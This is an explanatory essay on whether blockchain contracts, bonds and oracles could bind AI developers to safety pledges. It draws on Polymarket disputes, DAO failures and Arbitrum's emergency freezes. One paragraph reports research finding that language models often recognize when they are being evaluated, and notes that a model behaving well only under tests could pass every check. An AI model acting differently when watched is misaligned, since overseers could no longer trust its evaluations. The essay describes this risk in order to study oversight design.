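It is not clear that anyone did this for profit. According to the CoinDesk story *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, the biggest winner made just over $55,000, while the voter's 1.3 million tokens would have cost more than $2 million. The vote itself cost less than this comparison suggests, because the voter kept the tokens. The main risk was that people would lose confidence in UMA and the tokens would lose value. Liu and colleagues note that such a penalty is unrelated to what someone can gain from a particular market and doesn't compensate the people who lost their bets.

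Other voters also had a reason to go along. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, explains that rational voters try to agree with the majority, whether or not it is right. They usually expect the majority to choose the truth, but they may vote for a wrong answer if large holders visibly back it early. When the survey appeared, five wallets controlled 45.6 percent of UMA's votes and thirteen controlled more than 65 percent, enough to pass a ruling. Under UMA's rules, the winning answer counts as the correct one, so the vote had no independent check.

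Other disputes have been about what words mean. In a market with over $200 million in trading, people bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether this was a suit. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, report that the final ruling was "no" and provoked accusations of unfairness. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reports that a $345 million market stalled a year later over whether an interim agreement with Iran counted as "permanent" peace. A safety pledge that promised "adequate security" would cause at least as much disagreement.

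Clearer drafting may not prevent many of these disputes. Wen and colleagues gave AI models the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones and asked which had led to disputes. The best model was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They concluded that disputes come mainly from events, such as conflicting reports or late official confirmation, rather than from unclear rules. The experiment doesn't quite prove this, because a reader may miss an ambiguity until an event exposes it. Under either explanation, drafters cannot settle everything in advance.

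Polymarket deals with this by clarifying its rules as it goes. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications, most of which came after the request for a ruling. An AI pledge would probably need someone with the same power, who could also use a "clarification" to weaken the pledge.

### Who could report a breach?

UMA's voters can use news reports as evidence. But most evidence about an AI developer's conduct is inside the company, so the oracle would need access that the public lacks.

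The White House accord calls for outside auditors, who could check whether a company ran its promised tests before a release. But auditors visit only at intervals and depend heavily on the records the company gives them, so they may miss a breach. If the company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid offending it. Paying auditors from a common fund and assigning them at random would reduce this pressure. Auditors could also wrongly report a breach, for instance by mistaking a limited research trial for a release.

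Embedded evaluators work inside the company day to day, like the outsiders Anthropic gave employee-like access. They could notice things that never reach an auditor, such as staff using a dangerous model internally or an executive dismissing a warning. However, they depend on the company for their accounts and passwords, which it could revoke just before breaking its pledge. They may also become friends with its staff or hope for a job there.

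The contract therefore needs a rule for what happens when no report arrives. If a missing report counts as compliance, the company gains by blocking one. The contract could instead require the evaluator to sign an all-clear every month, and take the bond if none arrives. The company would then gain nothing by blocking the evaluator, but a dishonest evaluator could extort money by threatening not to sign, and an honest one could trigger the penalty by losing a password.

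Tamper-resistant hardware would rely less on individual honesty. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that other software on the same computer cannot read or alter. It can also sign a statement identifying the program that produced a result, so it could certify that a developer had run specific tests on a specific model. Some of Nvidia's AI chips already have this feature. According to Allen and colleagues, using it slows a small language model by less than 7 percent and larger ones hardly at all.

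These environments protect against hostile software better than against a person with physical access to the machine. To handle more memory, the versions now common in data centers encrypt identical pieces of data in identical ways. Researchers exploited this in an attack called TEE.Fail by intercepting signals on their way to the memory. Cloud customers rely on the data center's owner to keep such attackers out, but in a safety pledge, the owner may be the party with a reason to cheat. A manufacturer working with a spy agency could also certify a fake device. Even a perfect certificate would show only which program ran, not whether the tests were any good or whether the developer had a second model elsewhere.

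AI models could help to judge the evidence. Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket questions, using information available before UMA's ruling, and the best matched UMA 89.58 percent of the time. Newer models would probably match UMA more often, but UMA can be wrong, as the Ukraine ruling shows. For secret evidence, Allen and colleagues describe running a model in protected hardware, where it could inspect a company's code and release only its verdict. They leave open whether someone could design code to fool the model, and a leading AI developer would be unusually well equipped to try.

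### How large must the bond be?

The size of the bond depends on how often the oracle makes each kind of mistake. Let *G* be what the developer gains by breaking its pledge and *B* the bond. The oracle records a real breach with probability *q*, and records a breach that never happened with probability *f*. A developer that breaks the pledge can expect *G* − *qB*. A developer that keeps it can expect −*fB*, because it may lose the bond by mistake. Keeping the pledge is at least as good if −*fB* ≥ *G* − *qB*, which means that

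*B* ≥ *G* / (*q* − *f*).

Suppose an early release would earn a developer an extra $2 billion, the oracle has a 60 percent chance of catching a real breach, and the chance of a false record is 5 percent. The bond must then be at least $2 billion divided by 0.55, or about $3.6 billion. A developer that complies still expects to lose 5 percent of that, about $180 million. The next table shows how these figures change with the quality of the oracle, for the same $2 billion gain.

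| Chance of recording a real breach (*q*) | Chance of a false record (*f*) | Smallest sufficient bond | Expected loss if the developer complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | $2.2 billion | $22 million |
| 60% | 5% | $3.6 billion | $180 million |
| 60% | 20% | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| 30% | 5% | $8 billion | $400 million |

If false records are as likely as true ones, no bond is large enough, because the contract punishes honesty as often as cheating. Even with a fairly good oracle, a developer has to value the pledge highly to accept the expected loss. It also gives up what it could have earned on the money, which at 4 percent a year on $3.6 billion is about $144 million annually. These figures assume the developer cares only about average profits. One that could not survive losing the bond would be even less willing to sign.

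A more accurate oracle therefore reduces both the required bond and the amount a compliant developer expects to lose. If a single evaluator catches a real breach 80 percent of the time and reports a false one 10 percent of the time, the bond must be about $2.9 billion and the expected loss is about $290 million. Suppose the contract instead uses five such evaluators and records a breach only if at least three report it. If their mistakes are independent, they catch about 94 percent of real breaches and record a false one less than 1 percent of the time. The bond falls to $2.1 billion and the expected loss to about $18 million. But if all five rely on the same company logs, one falsified log can fool them all, and most of the benefit disappears.

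A large bond also creates a motive for bribery. A developer that knows the oracle is about to report it for breaking its pledge would pay up to $3.6 billion to stop the report. If the contract gave the forfeited money to a competitor, the competitor could afford a similar bribe for a false report. Sending the money to a charity reduces that danger, although a competitor might still want its rival to lose the money. Corrupting the oracle must therefore cost more than the bond.

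Liu and colleagues designed a system for prediction markets that applies the same principle. Voters lock up their own money, and a trusted reviewer can later take it from those who voted for a false answer. Anyone able to control the vote must stand to lose at least as much as they could gain. If controlling it takes half of the locked money, protecting a $3.6 billion bond requires voters to lock up about $7.3 billion in total. The same money cannot fully protect several bonds at once, because an attacker could corrupt all the votes and lose the money only once. By comparison, about $2 million worth of UMA tokens was enough to make someone one of UMA's five largest voters.

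The design would be hard to apply to AI. Liu and colleagues assume that voters can find the right answer from public evidence at a modest cost. In their simulation using Polymarket's records, rewards of less than $500 were enough for 99 percent of the markets the system accepted, even when checking the facts was expensive. Investigating an AI company would cost far more and require secret evidence. The guarantee also depends on an honest and competent reviewer, so the voters' money does not remove the need for a trusted institution.

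### Proposals for binding AI developers

Uses of blockchains to govern AI are modest, and the more ambitious proposals have not been carried out. Allen and colleagues found that projects such as Bittensor, a network for training AI on many people's computers, let token holders vote on things like how the network distributes rewards. They found no sign that large developers had handed control of their models to a DAO, and little commercial reason for them to do so without pressure from regulators or competitors.

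Allen and colleagues suggest slashing developers that fail to prove they trained a model as agreed. This helps because the developer must supply the evidence and the contract can easily detect a missing proof. But the proofs take far too much computation. In one benchmark, proving that a network with only 18 million parameters had produced a given output took about a minute on a powerful server. Large language models have many thousands of times as many parameters, and proving how someone trained a model is harder than proving a single output.

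Ordinary programs can be checked with less computation. A challenger repeats the calculation, and if the results differ, the contract requires both sides to submit the state of the computer's memory halfway through. If the two states match, the error is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. Repeated halving narrows a billion steps to one in about thirty rounds, and the contract then checks that step itself. Some blockchain systems already settle disputes this way. According to Allen and colleagues, the method has not yet worked for machine learning, probably because keeping a verifiable record of every change in memory adds too much work. Even a perfect proof that took little computation would cover only the models a developer discloses.

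An assurance contract binds its members only if enough others join. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, for example, backers pay only if a project reaches its target. The agent-run companies in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* would promise restraint on similar terms, and human-run companies could do the same. Five developers might each have until March 1 to deposit $3.6 billion. The contract would lock the money if all five paid and otherwise return every deposit. This solves part of the race between A and B, because neither has to bind itself alone. Code is well suited to this, because the contract can count the deposits without an oracle.

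If an assurance contract lapses when one member breaks it, a single false record of a violation frees every member. With five members and a 5 percent chance of a false record for each, the chance of at least one is about 23 percent. The contract could instead punish only the violator, but the members still bound by it would then fall behind. The founders also have to decide who must join. Requiring every serious competitor to join gives each one a veto, but any competitor they leave out can race ahead. If developers can agree on an oracle, they could still set up an assurance contract sooner than anything else proposed here, because it needs no new hardware or mathematics.

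If the pledge's rules were built into AI chips, they could be enforced by stopping the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design in which a separate processor would monitor how the owner uses an AI chip, and a sealed enclosure would protect the equipment from tampering. Such a system could enforce limits on things it can count. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations after about 116 days, and could then stop until the parties approved more.

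However, the number of operations is only a rough guide to danger. A developer might find a way to train a dangerous model with less computation, or use older chips without the enclosure. A design flaw could also affect every device at once, and the attacks on existing protected hardware are a reason to expect flaws. Chips that enforce limits would help most with a pledge about the size of training runs, provided nearly all suitable chips enforced them, but would help little with a pledge about what a model can do.

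Steve Omohundro's "Provable Contracts" would apply the same approach to machines in general. Secure hardware would let a device act only after checking a mathematical proof that the action complied with the rules. This could work for exactly defined rules, such as one requiring a drone to stay inside a certain area. But nobody has an exact definition of "cannot help a novice build a biological weapon", and getting better at finding proofs would not supply one. Allen and colleagues similarly object to cryptographic proofs about AI agents because many of the properties that make an agent trustworthy are too open-ended to encode. A proof about a program also doesn't show that the agent someone is dealing with is running that program.

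### Promises and threats

A contract that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. A developer could lock $3.6 billion in a contract that takes the money if the developer pauses before its competitors do, rather than if it fails to pause. The competitors would know that asking it to slow down was pointless, and would have to either give way or race. If two developers did this at the same time, neither could stop first without losing its money, even after discovering that its models were dangerous.

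During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed such a device, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand", to guarantee nuclear retaliation if an attack killed or disabled its leaders. The guarantee was meant to deter an attack, but it also left little opportunity to correct a false alarm. In the bond formula, a false record costs an innocent developer money, but when the automatic consequence is war, an acceptable value of *f* is probably unachievable.

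A commitment that helps everyone who signs it can still hurt people who didn't. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that better cooperation among AI agents could come at the expense of those outside the group, including people less able to use the same tools. Similarly, an assurance contract that lets five developers delay a dangerous model together could also help them keep prices high or delay a safer product that threatens their business.

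## What goes wrong when the rules cannot be changed?

A contract that nobody can change works well only if its drafters foresaw everything that mattered, and economists doubt that anyone can. In the theory of incomplete contracts, which Oliver Hart developed with Sanford Grossman and John Moore from the 1980s onward, every serious agreement has gaps because some events are too hard to foresee, to describe in advance or to prove to a court. Someone has to decide what happens in those gaps. This authority is called residual control, and in the theory it belongs to whoever owns the asset in question.

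Suppose a power station agrees to buy coal from a neighboring mine for twenty years, and a new pollution law then requires cleaner coal. If the contract doesn't cover this, the mine's owner decides whether to clean the coal and can charge heavily for it, because the power station cannot move. An investor who expects this may build a smaller station or buy the mine first.

Hart and Moore described a trade-off between rigid and flexible terms in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008). Flexible terms let the parties adapt, but each party may feel entitled to the best outcome the terms allow, and do worse work if it doesn't get it. Rigid terms prevent this conflict but may force both sides into an outcome that neither wants.

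An immutable contract is an extreme case because nobody has residual control. When something unforeseen happens, the program still runs, and whoever notices the gap first often benefits. Many DAOs let their members vote on changes, but Minn (2019), in *Towards Enhanced Oversight of “Self-Governing” Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, argues that DAO contracts are as imperfect as any others, and that it is unrealistic to expect majority votes to settle the resulting disputes fairly.

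### Flexibility and credibility

*Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (Sklaroff, 2017) argues that smart contracts remove useful kinds of flexibility, including vague language. In an ordinary contract, two companies can promise "commercially reasonable efforts" and work out what that means only if they disagree, which they usually don't. Programmers of a smart contract have to define every case beforehand, including many that never arise.

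Smart contracts also remove the freedom to overlook a breach. If a storm delays a supplier by two days, a customer who hopes to do business with it for years will usually waive the late fee, and may ask for a favor later. A smart contract would charge the fee unless someone had written an exception for storms. Sklaroff thought such costs could outweigh what automation saves in drafting and litigation.

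The argument against allowing exceptions is that whoever can make them can also use them to escape the commitment. In Kydland and Prescott's example, people would have stayed off the flood plain if the government had been unable to build flood defenses. The economist Thomas Schelling argued more generally in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to back down.

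Sklaroff's examples also differ from a safety pledge in who bears the consequences of leniency. The customer who forgives a late delivery is the one who had to wait. If two AI developers forgave each other for skipping a safety test, most of the risk would fall on people who had no part in the decision.

Which argument is stronger depends on the case, and a rough calculation, which comes from neither side, shows what it depends on. Let *r* be the chance that a developer would use a power of revision to escape a good rule, and *H* the harm that would follow. Let *p* be the chance that the rule turns out to be wrong, and *L* the loss from being unable to correct it. Leaving everything else aside, the fixed rule is better if

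*rH* > *pL*.

If *r* is 20 percent and *H* is $2 billion, the expected harm from escape is $400 million. If *L* is $1 billion, the fixed rule is better when the chance of an error is 10 percent and worse when it is 50 percent. The history of DAOs and other blockchain systems gives some idea of how errors arise and what they cost.

### A wallet that nobody could repair

In 2017, many young companies kept their money in multisignature wallets designed by the software company Parity Technologies. Each customer's wallet was a small contract that held ether, Ethereum's currency. To make wallets cheaper to set up, Parity put most of their instructions in a library, a single contract that all the wallets shared. This resembled the two-part design of an upgradeable system, except that the library's address was a permanent part of every wallet, so nobody could switch a wallet to a different library.

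In July, a thief used a flaw in the wallets to steal about 150,000 ether, worth roughly $30 million. Parity released a corrected library but made another mistake by not setting up the library itself as a wallet, which left anyone free to do so. On November 6, a user called devops199 ran the setup function, became the library's owner and then ran the function that deleted it. He wrote that he had done this by accident.

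The deletion disabled 587 wallets containing 513,774 ether, then worth about $150 million. The owners still had their keys and anyone could see the balances, but the wallets no longer had the code needed to make payments. According to Parity, a programmer had recommended in August that the company set up the library, but it considered this a minor improvement and left it for a later update.

The only remedy was to change Ethereum itself. In April 2018, Afri Schoedon of Parity submitted a proposal called EIP-999, which would have put a repaired library at the old address without taking money from anyone else. Opponents argued that if Ethereum rescued one group, everyone who lost money in future would lobby for the same treatment. Ethereum had already made an exception after the 2016 attack on The DAO, and many users did not want a second. In a poll weighted by holdings of ether, 55 percent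 opposed the proposal and 39 percent supported it. Ethereum's developers did not adopt EIP-999, and the money stayed frozen.

The opponents had a reasonable case, because reversing some losses makes a network's promise not to interfere less believable. But leaving the wallets shut protected the credibility of Ethereum as a whole while the wallets' owners bore the loss, and a commitment to keep those particular wallets shut was useful to no one.

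### Repairs that came too late

Rules that people can change may still be too rigid if the damage is done before they can change them. MakerDAO ran a lending system that issued Dai, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. Borrowers locked up ether worth at least one and a half times their loan. If the ether fell below that value, the system auctioned it to repay the debt. A borrower who owed $100 against slightly less than $150 of ether would lose $113 of it to the debt and a 13 percent penalty, and get about $37 back.

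On March 12, 2020, during the market panic over the pandemic, ether lost more than 40 percent of its value within a day. Thousands of loans went to auction. Heavy use of Ethereum drove up transaction fees, and most of the automated bidders either offered fees too low to get their bids through or ran short of Dai. An auction closed if ten minutes passed without a better bid. A few bidders realized they had no competition and offered almost nothing. They won more than a third of the auctions this way and took ether worth about $8.3 million.

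Many borrowers therefore lost everything they had locked up, and MakerDAO was left with millions of dollars in uncovered debt. The auction program had worked as written, but its designers had assumed that several people would always be bidding. That assumption failed in the kind of crash they had built the auctions to handle.

MakerDAO's members could change the auction rules, but only through a vote followed by a timelock. They discussed a faster option, shutting down the entire system, but decided against it. They later extended the ten-minute limit to six hours and created a quicker way to halt auctions. To cover the debt, MakerDAO issued and sold about 21,000 new governance tokens for 5.3 million Dai, which reduced the existing holders' share. The members voted not to compensate the borrowers.

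In September 2021, the members of Compound, another lending service, voted for new code that contained a mistake. The code changed how Compound divided rewards of COMP, its governance token, among its users. It calculated each user's reward by subtracting a starting value from a running total. Because a programmer had written "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to", the code used a starting value of zero for some users and credited them with enormous rewards.

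People noticed the faulty payments within hours of the update, but Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, announced that nobody could switch them off. Any change needed two days of review, three days of voting and a two-day timelock. The contract held about 280,000 COMP, worth roughly $80 million, and users who were owed nothing could keep claiming it. On October 3, somebody called a public function that moved another 202,000 COMP, worth about $68 million, from a reserve into the contract.

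Leshner asked people to return the tokens and keep 10 percent as a reward. He also threatened to report people to the tax authorities if they refused, and he later apologized. Some people returned their tokens. The repair took effect more than a week after the faulty update.

Nobody at Compound caught the mistake before it took effect, and the timelock then delayed the correction. Stopping a payment is usually less dangerous than starting one, so a system could apply a shorter delay to changes that only stop something. Many systems now let a security council make such changes faster.

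### Fixed code and a changing world

The Parity, MakerDAO and Compound failures all began with mistakes in the design or the code. A contract can also fail because something outside it has changed. Tornado Cash lets people hide where their ether came from. Users deposit equal amounts into a shared pool and can later withdraw to a new address. To withdraw, a user gives the contract a mathematical proof that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. In 2020, the developers gave up their power to change the pools.

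On December 6, 2026, the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the network's development, warned that BN254, the mathematical curve behind these proofs, "should now be treated as insecure" and advised Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reported that the curve was vulnerable to today's computers, though Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe. *Tornado Cash users withdraw $28M of ETH since BN256 cryptography warning* (Harrison, 2026) reported that the warning followed rapid advances in cryptography made with AI. Justin Drake, a former researcher at the foundation, said that a well-resourced attacker might soon be able to forge a proof for less than the hundreds of millions of dollars it could unlock.

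The weakness was already partly known. Cryptographers had designed the curve so that an attack would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. An earlier audit by the security firm Zellic, *BN254 security level*, put the figure at around 2¹⁰², about 67 million times fewer. The digital currency Zcash had already switched to a different curve for that reason, but nobody could make the same change to Tornado Cash.

The foundation could therefore only ask depositors to leave. By the next day they had withdrawn $28.5 million of about $460 million, Harrison reported. Some of the remaining depositors may have lost their keys or stopped following the news. Another privacy project that relies on the same curve replied that an attack would need more storage than exists on Earth. It still planned to upgrade the second version of its contracts, but the first version is immutable, so it had to ask users of that version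 to move their money.

Immutability had also protected Tornado Cash's depositors. An attacker took over the DAO that manages other parts of the system by awarding itself 1.2 million votes, more than the roughly 700,000 legitimate ones, according to Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* But the attacker could not rewrite the pools, because the DAO had no power over them.

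Even a flawless contract depends on Ethereum, whose developers regularly upgrade it. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas, and the planned Glamsterdam upgrade would raise the charges for storing and reading data. Developers last adjusted these charges in 2021, and stored data has grown considerably since then. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) explains that more accurate charges would let the network handle roughly three times as much basic activity.

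Some contracts contain fixed assumptions about gas. One common way to send ether gives the receiving contract 2,300 units of gas to respond. If a contract needed 2,200 units before the upgrade and 2,800 afterward, every such payment to it would fail, even though its code was the same. The foundation's researchers replayed past transactions under the new charges. Most gave the same result, and most of the problems disappeared if the sender allowed more gas. But a small number of contracts failed even then. Their owners need to change the code, which is impossible if the contract is immutable.

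In November 2026, the Ethereum Foundation reported that the security firm ChainSecurity had found a few projects that the upgrade would leave vulnerable. Ethereum's developers postponed the next stage of testing until the problems were resolved. They also have to consider their users' timetables, because some services built on Ethereum must complete a timelocked process before each upgrade and cannot speed it up (Ethereum Foundation, *Checkpoint 5*, 2025).

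The postponement was considerate, but the developers were free to go ahead. Anyone who backs a promise by locking a bond in an immutable contract for five years is relying on them to keep supporting that contract, because the promise won't hold if they stop.

### Safety tests that go out of date

An AI pledge would depend on things that change faster than gas charges. Suppose a developer agrees to forfeit a bond if it releases a model that scores above 80 percent on a certain biology test without strict safeguards. Two years later, every new model scores above 95 percent, including small ones that could not help anyone build a weapon. The test has become saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. The developer would still forfeit the bond if it released any of these models without strict safeguards.

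When Anthropic's quick biology tests stopped being informative, the company could look for better evidence because it was free to revise its policy. A fixed contract would have kept applying the old tests. That might have been safer for a while, but each needless restriction would have given the company a better argument for abandoning such contracts.

Limits on computation go out of date in the opposite direction. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about an eighth as many in two years. A contract that still stopped training at 10²⁶ operations would then permit considerably more capable models than its drafters intended.

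A test can also fail because the model recognizes it. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. In a random pair with one record of each kind, the best model would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time. Newer models are probably better at this. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass every check in the contract.

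Writing the test into a public, immutable contract would make this worse, since anyone could train a model on it. The developer and its evaluator could instead keep the test secret and record only its cryptographic hash on the blockchain, which would let them show later that they had not altered it. Once they revealed the test, however, models could be trained on it, so someone would have to write a new one.

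Under a fixed contract, a developer could even lose its bond for improving its safeguards. If the pledge names a particular filter for blocking dangerous requests, and researchers find a way around it, a responsible developer will replace it with a better one. The contract would then record that the required filter was missing and take the bond. The contract's drafters could avoid this by requiring a filter "at least as effective" as the original, but then the oracle would have to decide what counts as effective, which would give it residual control, in Hart's terms.

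These problems raise *p*, the chance that the rule turns out to be wrong. If a test has a one-in-three chance of becoming useless each year, it has a 67 percent chance of still being useful at the end of a one-year pledge and a 13 percent chance at the end of a five-year one.

Flaws in an AI pledge may also take longer to find. Compound's users found the faulty payments quickly because they could make money from them. Nobody earns anything by showing that a safety test has stopped working, and the developer may prefer not to know.

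### A mistaken payment and a mistaken pause

Blockchain failures are a poor guide to the size of *L*, the loss from being unable to correct a rule. Most transferred a known sum of money from one person to another. The ether that MakerDAO's borrowers lost went to the winning bidders, and Compound's users could return their tokens. Parity's customers did lose the use of their money, but a DAO or a company can in principle compensate people for a loss it can measure.

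A mistaken pause in AI development transfers nothing to anyone, but the developer loses revenue, and customers and perhaps patients wait for a useful product. The loss grows every week, and no one can recover the lost time. The developer still has the model, though, and can release it when the pause ends. The effects are harder to reverse if a less careful competitor takes the lead in the meantime, a risk Anthropic feared.

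Failing to pause could be much worse than pausing needlessly. A developer cannot recall a model once others have copied its weights, and no bond would compensate the victims of a pandemic. If a missed danger would do a hundred times as much harm as a needless pause, pausing is worthwhile, on average, whenever the chance of danger is above about 1 percent (1 in 101). At a chance of 2 percent, the rule would still be a good one even though 98 out of 100 pauses would be unnecessary.

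That is a reason to make a pause start automatically, even if the test is crude. But a crude test may often stop harmless models, and if nobody could end a pause, a single false alarm could shut down a useful model permanently, just as devops199 permanently froze the Parity wallets. Somebody therefore needs a reliable way to lift a pause, but that person could also lift one that was justified.

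## Who can override the code in an emergency?

People who can lift an automatic pause, or undo any other consequence the software has imposed, usually do so by replacing the software. Upgradeable contracts make this easy, so the most important questions are who may replace the code and what limits them.

### How a contract's code changes

In the usual two-contract design, the proxy contract holds the assets and the implementation contract holds the instructions. Suppose a savings service's proxy holds 10,000 ether. When a user asks to withdraw, the proxy looks up the implementation's address and runs the implementation's code on the proxy's own records and money.

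To upgrade the service, its programmers publish a new implementation, and whoever controls the proxy replaces the old address with the new one. The next withdrawal follows the new instructions, while users keep the same address and balances. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) describes how developers use this method to fix bugs and add features. The new instructions could also send all 10,000 ether to the person who wrote them. The paper cautions that developers need to check a contract after each upgrade as well as before launch.

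Sometimes a single key controls the proxy. Its holder can repair a flaw in minutes, but a thief who steals the key can change the code just as quickly, and if the holder loses it, nobody can repair the code. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) treats this as bad practice for a service with thousands of users. A multisignature group is safer, although its members may all work for the same company. A security council is normally a multisignature group whose members answer to the token holders through elections or a written constitution. Token holders can also keep the power and use it by voting, usually with a timelock.

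A vote doesn't guarantee that many people decide. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) covers 54 DAOs, in which many token holders let a delegate vote for them. In about two-thirds of those where the quorum could be compared with delegates' votes, the largest delegate had enough votes to meet it alone.

### How common is the power to override?

No one appears to have counted the DAOs that run on upgradeable contracts and identified who controls each one. Counts of smart contracts in general are easy to misread because they give an abandoned experiment the same weight as a contract holding a billion dollars. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) found that only 3 percent of 44 million smart contracts were upgradeable proxies. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) found 830,387 upgradeable contracts on two large networks, and their owners had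 upgraded only about a tenth of them. Contracts also share code. On Ethereum, 65,196 upgraded contracts depended on only 7,123 series of upgrades, so one replacement changed about nine contracts on average.

Studies of DAOs themselves find much more human control. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 public DAOs with large treasuries. Half of them voted off the blockchain and relied on a trusted party to carry out the result, and in all of these an authority could also veto a proposal. *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023) found that only three of the ten DAOs it studied had a timelock. Those that made payments through a multisignature wallet had no timelock, so their members had no guaranteed time to object between a vote and a payment.

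Many newer blockchain networks, called layer-2 networks, are similar. They process transactions cheaply and rely on Ethereum to keep the final record. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) cites a count by L2BEAT, a site that monitors these networks. Of the 83 networks counted, 79 gave users no time to withdraw before an upgrade took effect.

### Arbitrum's security council

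Arbitrum One is a large layer-2 network with an unusually well-documented security council. Any nine of the council's twelve members can change the network's core contracts immediately. Under the constitution that Arbitrum's DAO adopted in 2023, token holders elected half the council every six months. They could also remove a member early or take away the council's emergency powers.

The constitution allowed the council to act immediately only in a "security emergency", such as a critical vulnerability that could compromise the network. Afterward, the council had to publish a report explaining what it did and why. Ordinary changes to the core contracts require a vote and more than two weeks of delays, which give users who object time to move their assets back to Ethereum before the changes take effect.

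Requiring nine signatures makes the power harder to abuse, but it also makes it harder to act in an emergency. If each member has an 80 percent chance of being reachable within an hour, independently of the others, the chance of reaching at least nine is about 79 percent. Requiring only seven signatures would raise that chance to about 98 percent, but an attacker would need to bribe or hack two fewer people. Under the nine-signature rule, four members can block any action by refusing to sign.

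The council has mostly used its emergency power to repair flaws. In October 2025, it finished an upgrade about two hours after the Arbitrum Foundation notified it of a vulnerability, according to *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025). In May 2026, it took about 66 hours from the first warning to repair a flaw that would have let anyone stop the DAO's constitutional votes from taking effect, according to the council's own account, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). The slower response was safe because an attacker's message would have waited seven days in a queue, where the council could have canceled it.

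In both cases the council was protecting the network from a fault in its own software. But Arbitrum's software was working properly during the two freezes that made the council famous.

### Moving a thief's money without the key

In April 2026, attackers took about $292 million from the service Kelp DAO and moved some of it to Arbitrum. Arbitrum's Security Council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $70 million. The council's report, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), explains how. A contract on Ethereum called the Inbox passes messages to Arbitrum, and normally nobody can use it to send a message in another person's name. The council changed the Inbox's code to let itself do so, sent an instruction that appeared to come from the attackers' address and moved the ether to a holding address, then restored the original code. All this happened within a single Ethereum transaction, so nobody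 else could use the altered Inbox.

The council did the same thing six months later. On October 29, thieves stole $6.43 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Two companies that issue dollar-backed tokens responded first, because their contracts let them block any address. Basis Desk reported that Tether took no more than 37 minutes to block the stolen tokens it had issued, and that Circle froze another $823 million. On October 30, nine of Arbitrum's council members approved a transaction that moved 8,426 ether and about 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's governance token, out of the thieves' address. *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) valued them at $30 million, less than half a percent of what the thieves took.

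According to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), outsiders could see the change to the Inbox's code only in the log of events, because the Inbox was using the same code before and after the transaction. The transfers also used up the next serial numbers for the thief's transactions, so any transactions the thief had already signed with those numbers became unusable.

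The council let the token holders decide whether to return the assets. On November 5, Binance proposed that the DAO send them to an address of its choosing. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, set out the terms. Binance asked for nothing from the DAO's treasury and said the assets would offset what it had spent covering its customers' losses. Three of its companies would cover unlimited legal costs for the council's members, the Arbitrum Foundation and the developer Offchain Labs. A court order could halt the transfer.

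The proposal needed a quorum of 150 million ARB, about 1.5 percent of all tokens. By December 2, holders of 160.6 million had voted in favor, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026), so the proposal would pass if it had more support than opposition when voting closed on December 4. At least 18 more days then had to pass, which Goverland, a service for following DAO votes, lists as an eight-day wait on Arbitrum, about a week for the message to reach Ethereum, and a three-day wait there. Binance therefore could not receive the assets before about December 22, nearly eight weeks after nine people had frozen them.

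Ether fell from about $2,250 in early November to about $1,580 in early December, according to prices displayed by Basis Desk and CoinLab. The frozen ether lost about $5.7 million in value during the delay, when its owner could not have sold it.

The council could have released the assets much faster. Binance proposed returning them by altering the Inbox again, moving the assets and restoring the code, and nine council members could have taken all three steps without a vote. The rule that only a vote may release frozen assets therefore depends on the council's restraint, not on the software.

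### Was the council right?

One argument for the freezes is speed. Thieves can move money to another network within minutes, so a two-week vote would have been useless. Robby Greenfield, who commented on the council's April report, contrasted the freeze with the lending service Aave, where token holders could not adjust the rules quickly enough while about $8 billion was at risk. Supporters also stressed that the council had not touched ordinary users' money and had left the final destination of the frozen funds to a vote. The investor Haseeb Qureshi argued that "decentralization is not a suicide pact" (Capozzalo and Russo, 2026, *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?*).

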